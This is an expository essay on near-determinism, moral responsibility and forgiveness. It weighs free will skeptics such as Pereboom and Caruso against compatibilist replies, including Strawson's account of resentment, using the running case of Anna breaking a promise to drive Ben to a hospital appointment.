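# Near-determinism, moral responsibility and forgiveness

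## Near-determinism and the responsibility it puts in question

Near-determinism is the view that ordinary cause and effect settles what people choose and do, even if some events at the smallest physical scale happen by chance. The philosopher Ted Honderich gave the view its name. The view matters to ethics because people who blame, punish or forgive a wrongdoer usually assume that the wrongdoer could have acted better. It is unclear how much of that assumption holds if the causes of the wrong reach back to before the wrongdoer was born.

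Suppose Anna promises to drive her friend Ben to a hospital appointment that he has waited four months for. That morning she is offered a day at the lake and goes without calling him, so Ben misses the appointment. He would have no complaint if a truck had hit her car on the way to his house, but she remembered the promise and preferred the lake. Ben then learns that Anna's parents routinely broke their word to her and that she has an impulsive temperament that runs in the family. Those facts have causes that go back well before her birth. Should any of this change how Ben treats her? He might demand an apology, stay angry for a month, stop relying on her or forgive her, and the answer may not be the same for all four.

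### Determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix every event, including every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this means that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, logically entails everything that happens later. The definition refers to the whole world because the immediate causes of a choice tend to look harmless. In the encyclopedia's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he feels thirsty. His thirst seems more like a reason he has than a force pushing him. It is much more alarming to claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that Ted gets the beer, since he had no influence over the world in 1900.

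Determinism does not imply that people's actions make no difference, though some people conclude that it does. That conclusion is fatalism, a separate thesis on which certain events will happen whatever people do, typically because a god or destiny has arranged them. If fate had decreed that Ben would miss his appointment, he would have missed it even if Anna had been at his door at eight o'clock. Under determinism, he missed it because she chose the lake, and a text message from him the night before might have led her to choose differently, because the causes would then have been different. Determinists therefore have as much reason as anyone to deliberate, remind people and complain. They also don't have to believe that anybody could have predicted Anna's choice. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later, so prediction can be beyond any finite calculator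 even though the laws allow only one outcome.

### Honderich's fallback

Full determinism has few defenders today. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events at the scale of atoms and below have a probability but no sufficient cause. Honderich thought this interpretation was a muddle and held that no direct experiment had ever established an uncaused event. In case the physicists were right, he had a weaker position to fall back on, which he called near-determinism or determinism-where-it-matters. In his statement of it, quoted by the philosopher Gregg Caruso in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes* (2018), causal laws govern ordinary choices and the ordinary electrochemistry of the brain, so that "It's all cause and effect in what you might call real life."

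Near-determinism rests on the idea that brains and bodies consist of so many particles that small-scale chances average out. Russell (2017), in *Free Will and Affirmation*, reports that Honderich allowed that there might be indeterminism among small particles but denied that anything amplifies it to the scale of human action. An invented case in the encyclopedia's entry on determinism illustrates how little a strict failure of determinism might matter. In this case, a world runs by deterministic laws, except that once in a thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius, a particle pops into existence without a cause. Determinism is false of that world, but anyone in it who worried about free will would have no reason to feel relieved.

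The encyclopedia article *Determinism and Freedom* supports the same view with a dilemma. Either chance events among particles cancel out before they reach the scale of neurons, and so are irrelevant to choice, or they would show up at the large scale if they existed. There is no sign of uncaused events at the large scale, so in the second case they do not exist. The first half of the argument is sound. The second half is much weaker because it assumes that ordinary large-scale events never happen by chance, which opponents of near-determinism deny.

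Caruso accepts near-determinism under the label "hard-enough determinism". Tom Clark, who writes on naturalism (the view that human beings are wholly part of the natural order), defends a closely related view he calls *Pragmatic determinism*. Clark accepts that there may be real chance in nature but recommends that people treat behaviour, for all practical purposes, as the outcome of the causes at work. He argues that chance would not make anyone more responsible for an act than full causation would. Clark's position is a little safer than Honderich's because it could still hold if chance were found to operate at the scale of choices.

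Such a discovery is possible. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue against near-determinism from physics. A finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so on their account a quantity such as a molecule's position has no exact value past a certain decimal place. They add that the brain is chaotic, so this small indeterminacy can grow until a brain's present state leaves several futures open. Balaguer, in *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question* (2015), argues more modestly that nobody has good evidence either way. Neuroscientists treat the firing of neurons and the release of transmitter chemicals between them as matters of probability, and nobody has shown that coin tosses, catching chicken pox or human decisions all have sufficient causes. Balaguer seems right that the question is empirical and still open.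 Potter and colleagues do concede to Honderich's side that there is little evidence that a single quantum event can generally determine whether a neuron fires, and none in mammals that decisions generally depend on a single neuron firing. Their case relies instead on noise throughout the system.

### Why chance does not restore control

How much this dispute matters depends on the kind of freedom that responsibility requires. Honderich distinguished two kinds. Voluntariness is acting on one's own desires without compulsion; a man chained to a wall lacks it, and so does a woman who obeys someone holding a gun. Anna had it when she drove to the lake. Origination is a stronger kind of freedom, the power to make choices that no prior cause determines but that the chooser still controls. Most philosophers call this libertarian free will, which is unrelated to libertarian politics. Compatibilism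 is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and compatibilists usually defend it by refining the idea of voluntariness. Compatibilists and their opponents can agree that voluntariness is compatible with determinism and origination is not, but they disagree about which one responsibility requires.

If responsibility requires origination, near-determinism threatens it. Even if Potter and colleagues are right about the physics, that alone would not help, because chance gives a person no more control than causation does. Suppose that Anna's choice was undetermined. With her memories, wishes, habits and brain exactly as they were at the moment of choosing, she might have gone to Ben's house or to the lake. Now imagine two worlds that are identical up to that moment, one in which she drives to Ben's house and one in which she drives to the lake. Since nothing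 about Anna differs beforehand, nothing about her explains the different choices, and the outcome looks like luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* presents the same argument using a person who decides to steal. Critics of libertarianism conclude that if only luck separates the theft from the honest choice, the thief is not responsible for it. A random event in Anna's brain would be no more her doing than an event whose causes predate her birth. As Clark argues, a person has to cause a choice in order to originate it, and randomness does not help with that.

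Among the libertarians who have worked on this problem, Christopher Franklin appeals to the agent's reasons. Anna wanted a day at the lake, and this made her more likely to go, so her going was not a mere accident. This connects the act to her. But her loyalty to Ben made the other choice more likely in the same way, and given both motives, it is still a matter of chance which one she acted on.

Robert Kane replies with the example of a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, when it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it breaks, he may well be responsible, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane proposes that a person torn between duty and temptation is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. This is an odd picture of the mind, since few people try to make two incompatible decisions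 at the same moment, and it also postpones the difficulty. The man is to blame for breaking the glass only if he struck it freely. Kane therefore has to explain what makes the two efforts free, and he cannot appeal to earlier free choices to explain the first efforts in a person's life, because there were none.

Alfred Mele starts with those early choices. A small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, though until then there was a chance he would. It seems harsh to deny him any credit. Responsibility might begin in such small amounts and build up over the years as each choice shapes the odds of later ones. Mele's suggestion makes the luck in any one childhood choice less troubling without removing it, and Ben wants to know about an adult's serious promise.

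Balaguer gives the boldest answer. He imagines Ralph, who has equally good reasons for two options and picks one while still feeling torn. If God rolled back the universe and replayed the decision a hundred times, Ralph would pick each option about fifty times. Critics infer that Ralph is not in control. Balaguer draws the opposite conclusion, because if a man whose reasons were evenly balanced chose the same way every time, one would suspect that something outside his conscious reasons was pushing him. When the choice is undetermined, Ralph does the choosing and nothing makes him choose as he does. Balaguer has a good case that this is a kind of freedom worth wanting. It is less clear that Ralph could deserve punishment for choosing one option when nothing about him, up to the moment he chose, favoured it over the other.

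Two further proposals are meant to explain where control comes from. Some libertarians believe in agent causation, a power by which the person, and not any event inside her, causes the choice. Caruso grants that such a power could in theory supply the missing control, but he argues that it cannot be reconciled with the best physical theories. Potter and colleagues, who stay within physics, admit that it is hard to see how occasional random interruptions of a deterministic brain could give anyone control. They argue that noise throughout the system is different, because it leaves many futures open at every moment, so the organisation of the whole animal can affect which one happens. This may describe brains well, but the control then comes from the organisation, and Anna's organisation also has a history, much of which she did not choose.

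The argument from luck counts against the hope that chance could give us a kind of control that caused choices lack. It leaves open whether caused choices lack anything that matters, so a compatibilist can accept it. It also shows that the problem about Anna does not depend on whether the physics is deterministic. Caruso takes no official position on quantum indeterminism, and he thinks that responsibility of the relevant kind is under threat either way.

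### Being a cause, being answerable and deserving blame

The word "responsible" has several senses, and near-determinism threatens only some of them. Anna is responsible for the missed appointment in the sense that she caused it, as a snowstorm might have, and determinism doesn't threaten that. Unlike a snowstorm, she is also answerable for it, because she acted for reasons and Ben can ask what they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) credits this sense to Thomas Scanlon and Hilary Bok. On their account, Ben may ask Anna whether she thought she was doing the right thing. If her answer is poor, he may invite her to consider what the act reveals about her, and ask her to apologise or change her ways. Derk Pereboom, a leading critic of deserved blame, accepts answerability because he thinks its aims are forward-looking: protecting Ben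 against the next broken promise, reconciling the two of them, and making Anna more reliable.

Pereboom rejects basic desert. On his definition, people deserve blame in the basic sense if they deserve it just for having knowingly acted wrongly, apart from any good the blame would do, and they deserve praise in the basic sense if they deserve it just for having knowingly acted well. Blame is also not deserved in the basic sense if it depends on a rule people would agree to live by. If Ben may be angry with Anna only because anger keeps friends honest, or because everyone would accept a practice of getting angry at promise-breakers, then her desert is not basic.

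In daily life these grounds are hard to separate. Ben's anger may be what Anna deserves and may also teach her a lesson, and he can hardly tell by introspection which of the two he relies on. Caruso and Morris (2016) offer a test in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*. They describe a divine judge who knows everything about every human life, did not necessarily create the people being judged, and sentences them after death, when a sentence can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. Would it ever be right for this judge to treat Anna even slightly worse than a friend who kept the same promise? Anyone who answers yes believes in basic desert, though someone who answers no may still have good reasons of another kind to blame Anna.

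Caruso and Morris used an all-knowing judge in the afterlife to keep practical concerns about punishment from affecting people's answers. People asked about punishment on earth may favour it because it is useful, which makes their belief in desert look stronger than it is, or oppose it because real courts convict the innocent or punish too harshly, which makes that belief look weaker. Galen Strawson, an earlier critic of moral responsibility, had asked whether anyone could deserve eternal torment in hell. Caruso and Morris asked instead whether anyone could deserve any difference in treatment at all, since a person might believe in desert and still recoil from endless torment.

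Answering no in this test settles more about punishment than about resentment, since one could think that Anna deserves an angry word from Ben but not a sentence from a god. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* defends a similar position, on which a wrongdoer without free will may deserve protest in the basic sense but not punishment. Ben may therefore need to think about resentment and punishment separately.

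Philosophers who take near-determinism seriously have drawn four different conclusions about people like Anna. Free will skeptics such as Pereboom and Caruso hold that no one has the control over action needed to deserve blame or praise in the basic sense. Compatibilists hold that Anna can deserve blame even if her choice had causes from before she was born, because deserving blame depends on the kind of causes a choice has. Honderich took a middle position, that people should give up the part of blame that depends on origination and keep the part that depends on voluntariness. Saul Smilansky thinks the belief in origination does so much good that philosophers should leave it in place, even if it is false.

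## The view that no one deserves blame

Free will skeptics deny that Anna deserves to suffer for breaking her promise, even if she suffers only the sting of Ben's anger. The leading skeptics, including Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso, Bruce Waller and Neil Levy, are optimistic skeptics, who also believe that life without deserved blame would be no worse than life with it, and perhaps better. The two claims need separate arguments, since blame might do a lot of good even if nobody deserved it.

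The obvious argument for the first claim is that Anna could not have done otherwise. Pereboom does not rely on it, because of an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own, not knowing that a man called Black has arranged to manipulate him into shooting if he is about to hold back. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he still seems to be to blame. Caruso explains in his *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a summary of Pereboom's 2014 book, that Pereboom instead holds that people deserve blame only if they are the source of what they do, and that they are not its source if causes beyond their control settled it. Compatibilists reply that Anna is the source of her act in every way that matters, since it came from her own wishes and thinking. Pereboom's four cases are meant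 to show that this is not enough.

### Four ways to cause a murder

In each case Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own advantage, and does so. He meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for acting freely. The decision is in character, because selfish reasons often sway him strongly, and the desire behind it is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire. He responds to reasons, so he would have held back if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can understand moral reasons and often acts on them when he has little to gain by ignoring them. Anna probably met the same conditions when she drove to the lake.

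In the first case, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by something like radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. If they had not pressed it, he would have let her live. Many people feel that Plum does not deserve blame in this case.

In the second case, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, so that he grows up to be often selfish and is bound to decide on murder in these circumstances. Pereboom thinks it would be arbitrary to blame Plum in this case but not in the first merely because the interference came forty years before the crime instead of a few seconds.

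In the third case, Plum's community trained him to be selfish, with no neuroscientists involved, and the training was over before he was able to resist it. This is similar to Anna's childhood with parents who routinely broke their word.

The fourth case is ordinary determinism. Plum had a normal upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including his decision. The process in his brain when he decides is the same in all four cases.

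Anyone who excuses Plum when scientists press the button but blames him in the ordinary case has to say at which point between the two cases he became blameworthy. Pereboom argues that it doesn't matter that other people shaped Plum's decision only in the first three cases. If a machine that came together by accident replaced the neuroscientists and had the same effect, Plum would seem no more to blame. Pereboom concludes that Plum is blameless in all four cases because causes beyond his control settled his decision. The ordinary case assumes full determinism, but a little chance in Plum's brain would not make him blameworthy, since chance gives him no extra control.

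Some compatibilists look for a difference that Pereboom has missed, which philosophers call a soft-line reply. John Martin Fischer proposes that people are responsible only when the reasoning they act on has become their own. When the scientists press the button, Plum has had no chance to make the selfish reasoning his own, but if they programmed him at birth, he has had a lifetime to do so. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that outside influences affect people's reasoning all the time. People behave worse after bad news and judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell, and nobody concludes that their reasoning has stopped being theirs. The button may have no greater effect than these. Suppose the scientists calculate that fifteen units of selfishness will be just enough to make Plum decide to kill White that day, and they supply fifteen. Their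 influence is not irresistible, because if a good journal had accepted Plum's paper that day, it would have taken sixteen units and White would have lived.

Buckareff (2025) goes further than Fischer in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that a person manipulated this directly does not act intentionally at all. If that is right, we cannot conclude anything about ordinary choices from the button case. Pereboom could still start his argument with the case in which scientists program Plum at birth, though it is harder to feel sure that Plum is blameless there.

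Michael McKenna, himself a compatibilist, thinks that replies of this kind only postpone the problem. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, he notes that a skeptic can keep revising the story until the manipulated person meets whatever condition the compatibilist has named. To stop this, compatibilists would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a normal decision, and McKenna knows of none. He prefers a hard-line reply, which accepts that the four cases are alike but reasons through them in the opposite direction. It starts with the ordinary Plum, who grew up like anyone else and is capable of remorse, pride, resentment and gratitude. An open-minded person should say it is at least not clear that this man is blameless. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, it is not clear that Plum is blameless in the button case either.

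Pereboom replies that McKenna's argument applies only to people who are undecided about the ordinary Plum because they have stopped looking for evidence and settled on "unclear". Someone still looking, he says, should treat the button case as new evidence. Pereboom seems right, because a confident judgment about one case ought to influence an undecided judgment about a similar one. But the facts about Plum's emotional life are evidence too, and some people will come away less confident that he is blameless when the scientists press the button. Pereboom admits that his argument is "not rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist who does not share his intuitions need not be irrational. Still, anyone who thinks Anna deserves blame must either find a relevant difference between her case and the button case or accept that a man could deserve blame for a murder that strangers brought about by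 pressing a button.

### Luck in character and in circumstance

Neil Levy reaches the same conclusion without relying on neuroscience, by arguing that luck affects everything people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts something as luck for a person if it matters to her, she has no direct control over it, and it either could easily have gone differently or does go differently for many other people. For example, winning a lottery is luck because the winner could easily have lost, and being born a genius is luck because most people are not.

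Levy is mainly concerned with two kinds of luck. Constitutive luck is luck in a person's traits and dispositions, such as Anna's impulsive temperament and what she learned from her parents. Present luck is luck in the circumstances around the time of a choice, including the person's mood and which considerations happen to come to mind. Anna was unlucky that the offer of a day at the lake came that particular morning, and perhaps also that she didn't picture Ben waiting at his window. Levy argues that every morally significant act is subject to constitutive luck, present luck or both. He thinks each kind removes responsibility, so he concludes that nobody is responsible for any such act. This argument, which he calls the luck pincer, doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

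The best compatibilist answer is that people gradually take responsibility for the traits they started with. Anna is an adult who has had years to notice that she drops her friends when something better turns up, and she could have worked on it. Levy replies that if she had tried to change, it would have been because she already had enough conscience to want to, or because a friend happened to say the right thing when she was ready to listen. Having that conscience is constitutive luck, and hearing the friend's remark at the right time is present luck. Levy concludes that such efforts can't make her responsible for her traits, because "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck".

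This is a serious reply, but it depends partly on how Levy defines luck. He says that people have direct control over something only if they know of a simple action that would very probably bring it about. Nobody can become honest through a simple action, so a woman who has worked at being honest for twenty years still lacks direct control over her honesty, and it counts as luck if most people around her are less honest. A definition this broad makes it easy to find luck everywhere, but harder to believe that luck always removes responsibility completely.

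Compatibilists can also deny that people need control over their characters to control their acts. Alfred Mele made this point against a related argument by Galen Strawson, who held that people could be truly responsible for what they do only if they had made themselves what they are, which he thought impossible. Mele suggested that although it may not be up to Anna what sort of person she is, it can still be up to her whether she drives to the lake. Skeptics find it very odd to say that an act is up to someone when nothing that went into it was. As with Plum, the two sides disagree about whether a choice can be a person's own in the way that desert requires if everything that produced it came from elsewhere.

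Some compatibilists think that a person's history is irrelevant and that only the quality of her will when she acts matters. Levy replies that ignorance is often an excuse. A sixteenth-century surgeon who killed his patient by operating with unwashed hands was not to blame, because he had the bad luck to live before anyone knew about germs. Levy thinks that many wrongdoers resemble the surgeon, since people who have formed bad moral views usually cannot see how badly they formed them. This may well excuse much cruelty done with a clear conscience, but it hardly excuses Anna, who remembered her promise and presumably knew that breaking it was wrong.

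### Why blame feels deserved

If these arguments are good, it is puzzling that almost everyone is so sure that wrongdoers deserve blame. Bruce Waller's *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility* is about this puzzle, and Caruso discusses it in Lake's symposium on the book. Waller notices that philosophers are far more confident of moral responsibility than of any argument for it. Peter van Inwagen, for example, argues that determinism rules out free will. But he has written that he would become a compatibilist if there were ever compelling scientific reasons to believe in determinism, because it would be absurd to deny that people are morally responsible.

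Waller traces this confidence mostly to what he calls the strike-back emotion, the urge to hit back when someone harms us, which humans share with chimpanzees and rats. He also gives three supporting causes. People tend to believe, often without realising it, that the world is just. They live among courts and customs that take responsibility for granted, so a challenge to it hardly makes sense to them. They also overestimate how much conscious reasoning guides their actions. Caruso argues in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge* that the urge to strike back comes first and that people need the idea of desert to justify it. He adds that belief in a just world leads people to blame the victims of rape and poverty, because an innocent victim is evidence that the world is unfair.

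Waller's account gives people a reason to distrust the feeling that blame is obviously deserved, especially when they are angry, but it does not prove that desert is an illusion. Fear of snakes also has animal roots, yet some snakes are dangerous. And the feeling that Plum is blameless when scientists press a button, which skeptics rely on, presumably has psychological causes too. John Lemos, a libertarian who contributed to the symposium, questions the link between revenge and desert. He thinks that the strike-back emotion is distinct from the belief in moral responsibility and that the belief may even restrain it. For example, if Ben thinks that Anna deserves only a sharp word, he has a reason not to slash her tyres.

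### What would replace blame

Pereboom builds a form of blame on answerability and its aims of protection, reconciliation and better character. He adapts it from McKenna, who thinks of blame as part of a conversation. Pereboom wants Ben to ask Anna for her reasons rather than shrug and say that she couldn't help it. She may offer an excuse that he hadn't thought of. If she has none, he tries to get her to see that she tends to let people down when something better comes along, and asks her to work on it. If she does, he can start to rely on her again.

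All of this works only if Anna can respond to reasons. Many compatibilists think this ability is the main thing that makes people deserve blame, but Pereboom thinks it only makes them worth reasoning with.

The feelings behind the conversation would change as well. Pereboom defines resentment as anger at someone for wronging oneself, and indignation as anger at someone for wronging a third person. He believes both always involve the thought that the wrongdoer deserves the anger, so a skeptic cannot consistently endorse them. Ben can still be hurt, shocked or disappointed. If the wrong was serious, he can also feel sorrow about it and concern for Anna, and resolve not to let it happen again. Pereboom thinks telling her so would convey everything she needs to know.

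In a 2021 book, Pereboom describes a substitute for moral anger that he calls the stance of moral protest. According to Pamela Hieronymi's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone who takes this stance opposes a wrongdoer for what she did, or for her tendency to do such things, and typically aims to change how she will behave. The protest may be confrontational, and its ultimate goal may be broader, such as a better family life or a more just society. Pereboom's models are Gandhi and Martin Luther King. One of Hieronymi's objections is that her own resentment has no such aims and needs none.

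Protest may not be enough against someone who is dangerous. For self-defence, Pereboom allows a "measured aggressive stance", in which a person is worked up enough to fight but does not think the attacker deserves pain. In his 2014 book he had allowed fury for the same purpose, arguing that bears and wolves feel it without any idea of desert. These additions matter because sorrow works best on people who care whether they have caused it. Anna is Ben's friend and will probably mind that he is sad, but a bully who enjoys having power over others may not.

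Guilt seems harder to give up, since people who feel no guilt may have no motive to improve or apologise. Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, accept that guilt involves believing that one deserves blame, and they borrow a replacement from Waller. Anna can admit that she did something bad, feel deep sorrow about it and resolve to change. She would give up only the belief that she deserves to feel bad. This seems to keep what is useful in guilt, provided that her sorrow is about what she did to Ben, since sorrow about something she didn't do, such as a flood, would give her no reason to reform.

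Part of gratitude would survive too. Suppose a neighbour drives Ben to his next appointment. Ben can be thankful to her and delighted by what she did, just as people are thankful to a small child for a kindness without thinking the child deserves credit. He would give up only the thought that she deserves praise in the basic sense. Pereboom thinks love needs no revision, because it is mainly wishing someone well, sharing their aims and wanting to be with them. He also keeps forgiveness but redefines it as giving up the stance of moral protest.

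P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, was pessimistic about changes like these. He used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to other people's good or ill will. He feared that without them people would be left with an "objective" attitude and see one another as problems to manage or treat. Pereboom agrees that this would ruin personal relationships but denies that the changes would lead to it, because someone who is disappointed in a friend and argues with her is not treating her as a thing to manage. He is convincing about disappointment, because people rarely feel it towards anything they don't regard as capable of better.

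People also probably couldn't stop resenting each other just by deciding to. The skeptics answer with Shaun Nichols's distinction between immediate emotional reactions and those that leave time for reflection. Caruso doubts that he could avoid resentment if someone seriously wronged his wife and daughter. He thinks people have more control once they have had time to think, and can at least refuse to treat their anger as a justification for hurting anyone. On this view, Ben need not reproach himself for being furious when he realised that Anna wasn't coming, but he should be warier of being furious a month later.

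### Anger and compassion

Pereboom argues for these replacements partly because he thinks moral anger tends to do harm. People who express it often intend to hurt, and the people they are angry with often fight back when they might have apologised. Anger also makes people more likely to blame someone mistakenly, and it fuels ethnic conflict when members of one group believe that another group deserves blame for an atrocity. Pereboom expects that people who no longer believed in basic desert would get angry less often and act on their anger less. In his 2021 book he argues, citing several studies, that anger tends to make matters worse even when the angry person does not want revenge.

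Waller thinks better of anger than Pereboom does. He is glad that cruel acts make him angry, but he does not rely on anger to decide what to do. His position is easier to live with and may be wiser. Anger can help Ben notice that a friend has treated him badly, even if the first thing it prompts him to say would end the friendship.

Caruso's *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the optimistic side. He argues that moral anger burdens the person who feels it and endangers its target. He thinks that giving up belief in free will relieves people of that burden and makes compassion easier, because they come to see themselves and others as products of conditions they did not control. He also argues that skepticism about free will makes it easier to develop the virtues that matter most for living well, and he names empathy, humility and loving-kindness among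 those worth cultivating. He insists that this does not mean being passive about harm.

This account makes the skeptical life sound attractive, but people who believe in blame can have some of what makes it attractive. Ben could believe that Anna deserves blame and still feel compassion for the child whose parents never kept their word. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Caruso about the book in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (2026), thought afterwards that they differ more about words than about substance. Carroll also thought that Caruso rejects free will because of what follows from believing in it, above all the idea that people may deserve punishment. If that were Caruso's only reason, it would be a poor one, since a true belief can have bad effects. He needs the arguments about manipulation and luck to show that no one deserves blame, and the claims about anger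 and compassion to show that people can live well while believing it.

### Whether wrongdoers can deserve protest

Pereboom justifies protest by the good it does. In *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too*, Leigh Vicens argues that people can also deserve protest in the basic sense, even if nobody has free will. She asks us to imagine someone whose behaviour reveals a deep contempt for people of a certain ethnicity. In her view, it is right to take a stand against his actions and the attitude behind them simply because of what he is like and what he did, even if the protest achieves nothing. To support this, she cites a case from the philosopher Robert Adams, who imagines the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer silently refusing to give the Nazi salute. Bonhoeffer would have suffered greatly for the gesture and changed nothing, but Adams still finds it admirable.

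Vicens separates desert from other reasons a response may or may not be fitting. A wife who is always late should not scold her husband for making them late, but that is because of her own lateness, not because of what he deserves. To remove such complications, Vicens borrows Caruso and Morris's divine judge. She can imagine this judge condemning the evil people did without punishing anyone, and she thinks those people would deserve the condemnation.

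Vicens considers the objection that she and Pereboom hardly disagree, since both reject causing pain as payback. Skeptics can support this objection with Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, which defines basic desert so that wrongdoers would deserve the harm of blame and punishment. Caruso and Pereboom also accept that an act can reflect badly on someone's character whether or not she deserves anything for it. If protest need not aim at harm, a skeptic can agree that contempt calls for protest. Vicens would not accept this definition of basic desert, because she thinks someone who commits a minor wrong may deserve a response but no suffering.

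The reply answers much of her argument, but the two views still differ in practice. Suppose that Anna will never change, that nobody else will hear what Ben says and that he is finished with the friendship. Vicens can say that Ben still has a reason to tell Anna it was a rotten thing to do. On Pereboom's view he seems to have no such reason, because telling her would do no good. Many people will side with Vicens. But Ben's words will probably hurt Anna even if he doesn't mean them to. If it is all right to hurt her just because of what she did, protest begins to look like the deserved harm that skeptics reject.

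### Whether "ought" survives

The most worrying objection is that the skeptics' argument may rule out right and wrong as well as blame. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if she is able to do it. If determinism means that Anna could not have driven to Ben's house, then it is false that she ought to have. On a common view, an act is wrong only if the person ought not to have done it, so Anna would have done nothing wrong and Ben would have nothing to protest about.

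Pereboom thinks that obligation requires the ability to do otherwise, although blame, as Frankfurt's example suggests, does not. When people say that someone ought to do something, they are usually directing her to do it, and it makes no sense to direct her to do what she can't. So he concedes that if determinism rules out alternatives, it is neither true nor fair to tell Anna that she ought to have come.

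Pereboom thinks that this view leaves room for two kinds of moral judgment. The first is that acts are good or bad. If a serial killer acts because of a degenerative brain disease, people may stop blaming him, but they still think that the killings were bad. Pereboom and Caruso suggest that such judgments are probably enough for moral life. The second uses a weaker "ought", which Pereboom calls the "ought" of axiological recommendation. To tell someone that she ought, in this sense, to do something is to say that it would be better if she did it, and to recommend that she do it. Pereboom's example is a husband who cannot control his abusive behaviour. One can reasonably tell him that he ought not to behave like that in future, if he may yet gain the self-control and hearing this may help him do so. In the same sense, Ben can tell Anna that she ought to keep her promises from now on.

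Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, argues that free will skepticism threatens obligation more than Pereboom allows. Pereboom treats the threat as one that arises if determinism is true, but he also holds that chance gives people no more control than determinism does. If people can be obliged to do only what they have control over, then they have no obligations in a world with chance either. Nelkin adds that Pereboom uses the right of self-defence to justify detaining dangerous people, on the model of quarantine, instead of punishing them. Having a right seems to mean that others have a duty to respect it, so it is unclear how anyone could have rights if no one can have duties.

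Nelkin does not call this a contradiction. The last person on earth might still have a right to life, because anyone else who came along would have a duty not to kill her. Similarly, people might have rights in a world where nobody happens to be capable of duties, as long as duties are possible in principle. Pereboom might be able to argue this, since he rejects agent causation mainly on empirical grounds and leaves open whether the idea is coherent. Nelkin also asks whether friendship could survive without obligations, and Pereboom answers that something else could serve nearly the same purpose.

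That would still be a real loss for Ben. His complaint is that Anna owed him the lift because she had promised it, not just that it would have been better if she had come or that she should be more reliable next year. Pereboom's recommendation is about her future conduct, and a stranger could also judge that her act was bad, so neither captures what Ben in particular can hold against her. A skeptic might avoid this loss by rejecting Pereboom's concession. Anna remembered the appointment, had a working car and would have reached Ben's house if she had decided to go. In the everyday sense she could have come, and perhaps obligation requires no more than that. The skeptic would then have to explain why this everyday ability is enough for Anna to have owed Ben the lift but not for her to deserve blame for going to the lake.

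## The view that blame is justified even if our acts are determined

Compatibilists reply to the skeptic that if Anna's everyday ability to keep the promise was enough for her to owe Ben the lift, it was also enough for her to deserve blame for going to the lake. But the most influential compatibilist argument starts from Ben's anger rather than Anna's abilities. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson concluded that what people respond to when they resent someone would still be there if determinism were true.

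Strawson was trying to end a stalemate. Some philosophers defended blame and punishment by arguing that both make people behave better, and would do so even if determinism were true. Their opponents replied that blame is justified only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agreed with the first group that determinism doesn't undermine blame, but he thought that justifying blame only by its usefulness left out something vital. He looked for it in how people feel about the way others treat them.

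### What resentment responds to

If a man treads on Ben's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help or did it out of contempt. Ben will resent the contempt in a way he won't resent the slip. Gratitude works similarly, since people thank someone who meant to help them but not someone whose plans benefited them by accident. Strawson's explanation is that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them. They react to the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference that the person's conduct shows. *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism* (Hieronymi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who is frustrated to find a flat tyre but feels no resentment until she learns that somebody let the air out on purpose, with her in mind.

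Strawson included indignation in the same family, along with guilt, which is a reaction to one's own ill will towards others. All these feelings rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable regard. Strawson thought that making this demand just means being prone to the feelings, so someone who was never disposed to mind how anyone treated anyone would not be making it.

On this account, Anna harmed Ben in two ways. He missed his appointment, which would also have happened if a truck had hit her car. He also found out how little his appointment mattered to her compared with a day at the lake, and he resents this second harm.

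### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson then asked when people ought to stop resenting someone. One such case is when they discover an excuse, which shows that the injury did not come from ill will or indifference. Perhaps the person didn't know what he was doing, or someone pushed him, or every alternative was worse. If Anna had left Ben waiting because she stopped to help people in a car crash, he would have no reason to resent it. He would still regard her as a friend who owes him consideration, and she would presumably ring him to explain. Strawson saw offering and accepting excuses as an ordinary part of friendship, because things go wrong and situations are complicated.

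An exemption changes how one sees the person instead of the injury. Strawson's examples include small children, people with severe mental illness and people acting on a suggestion planted under hypnosis. A man in the grip of a delusion may really want to hurt Ben, so he has no excuse in Strawson's sense, but Ben can't sensibly expect the same regard from him as from Anna. Ben will tend to take the objective attitude and think about treatment or precautions. He may pity or fear the man, or even feel some kinds of love for him. Strawson says that Ben could fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him.

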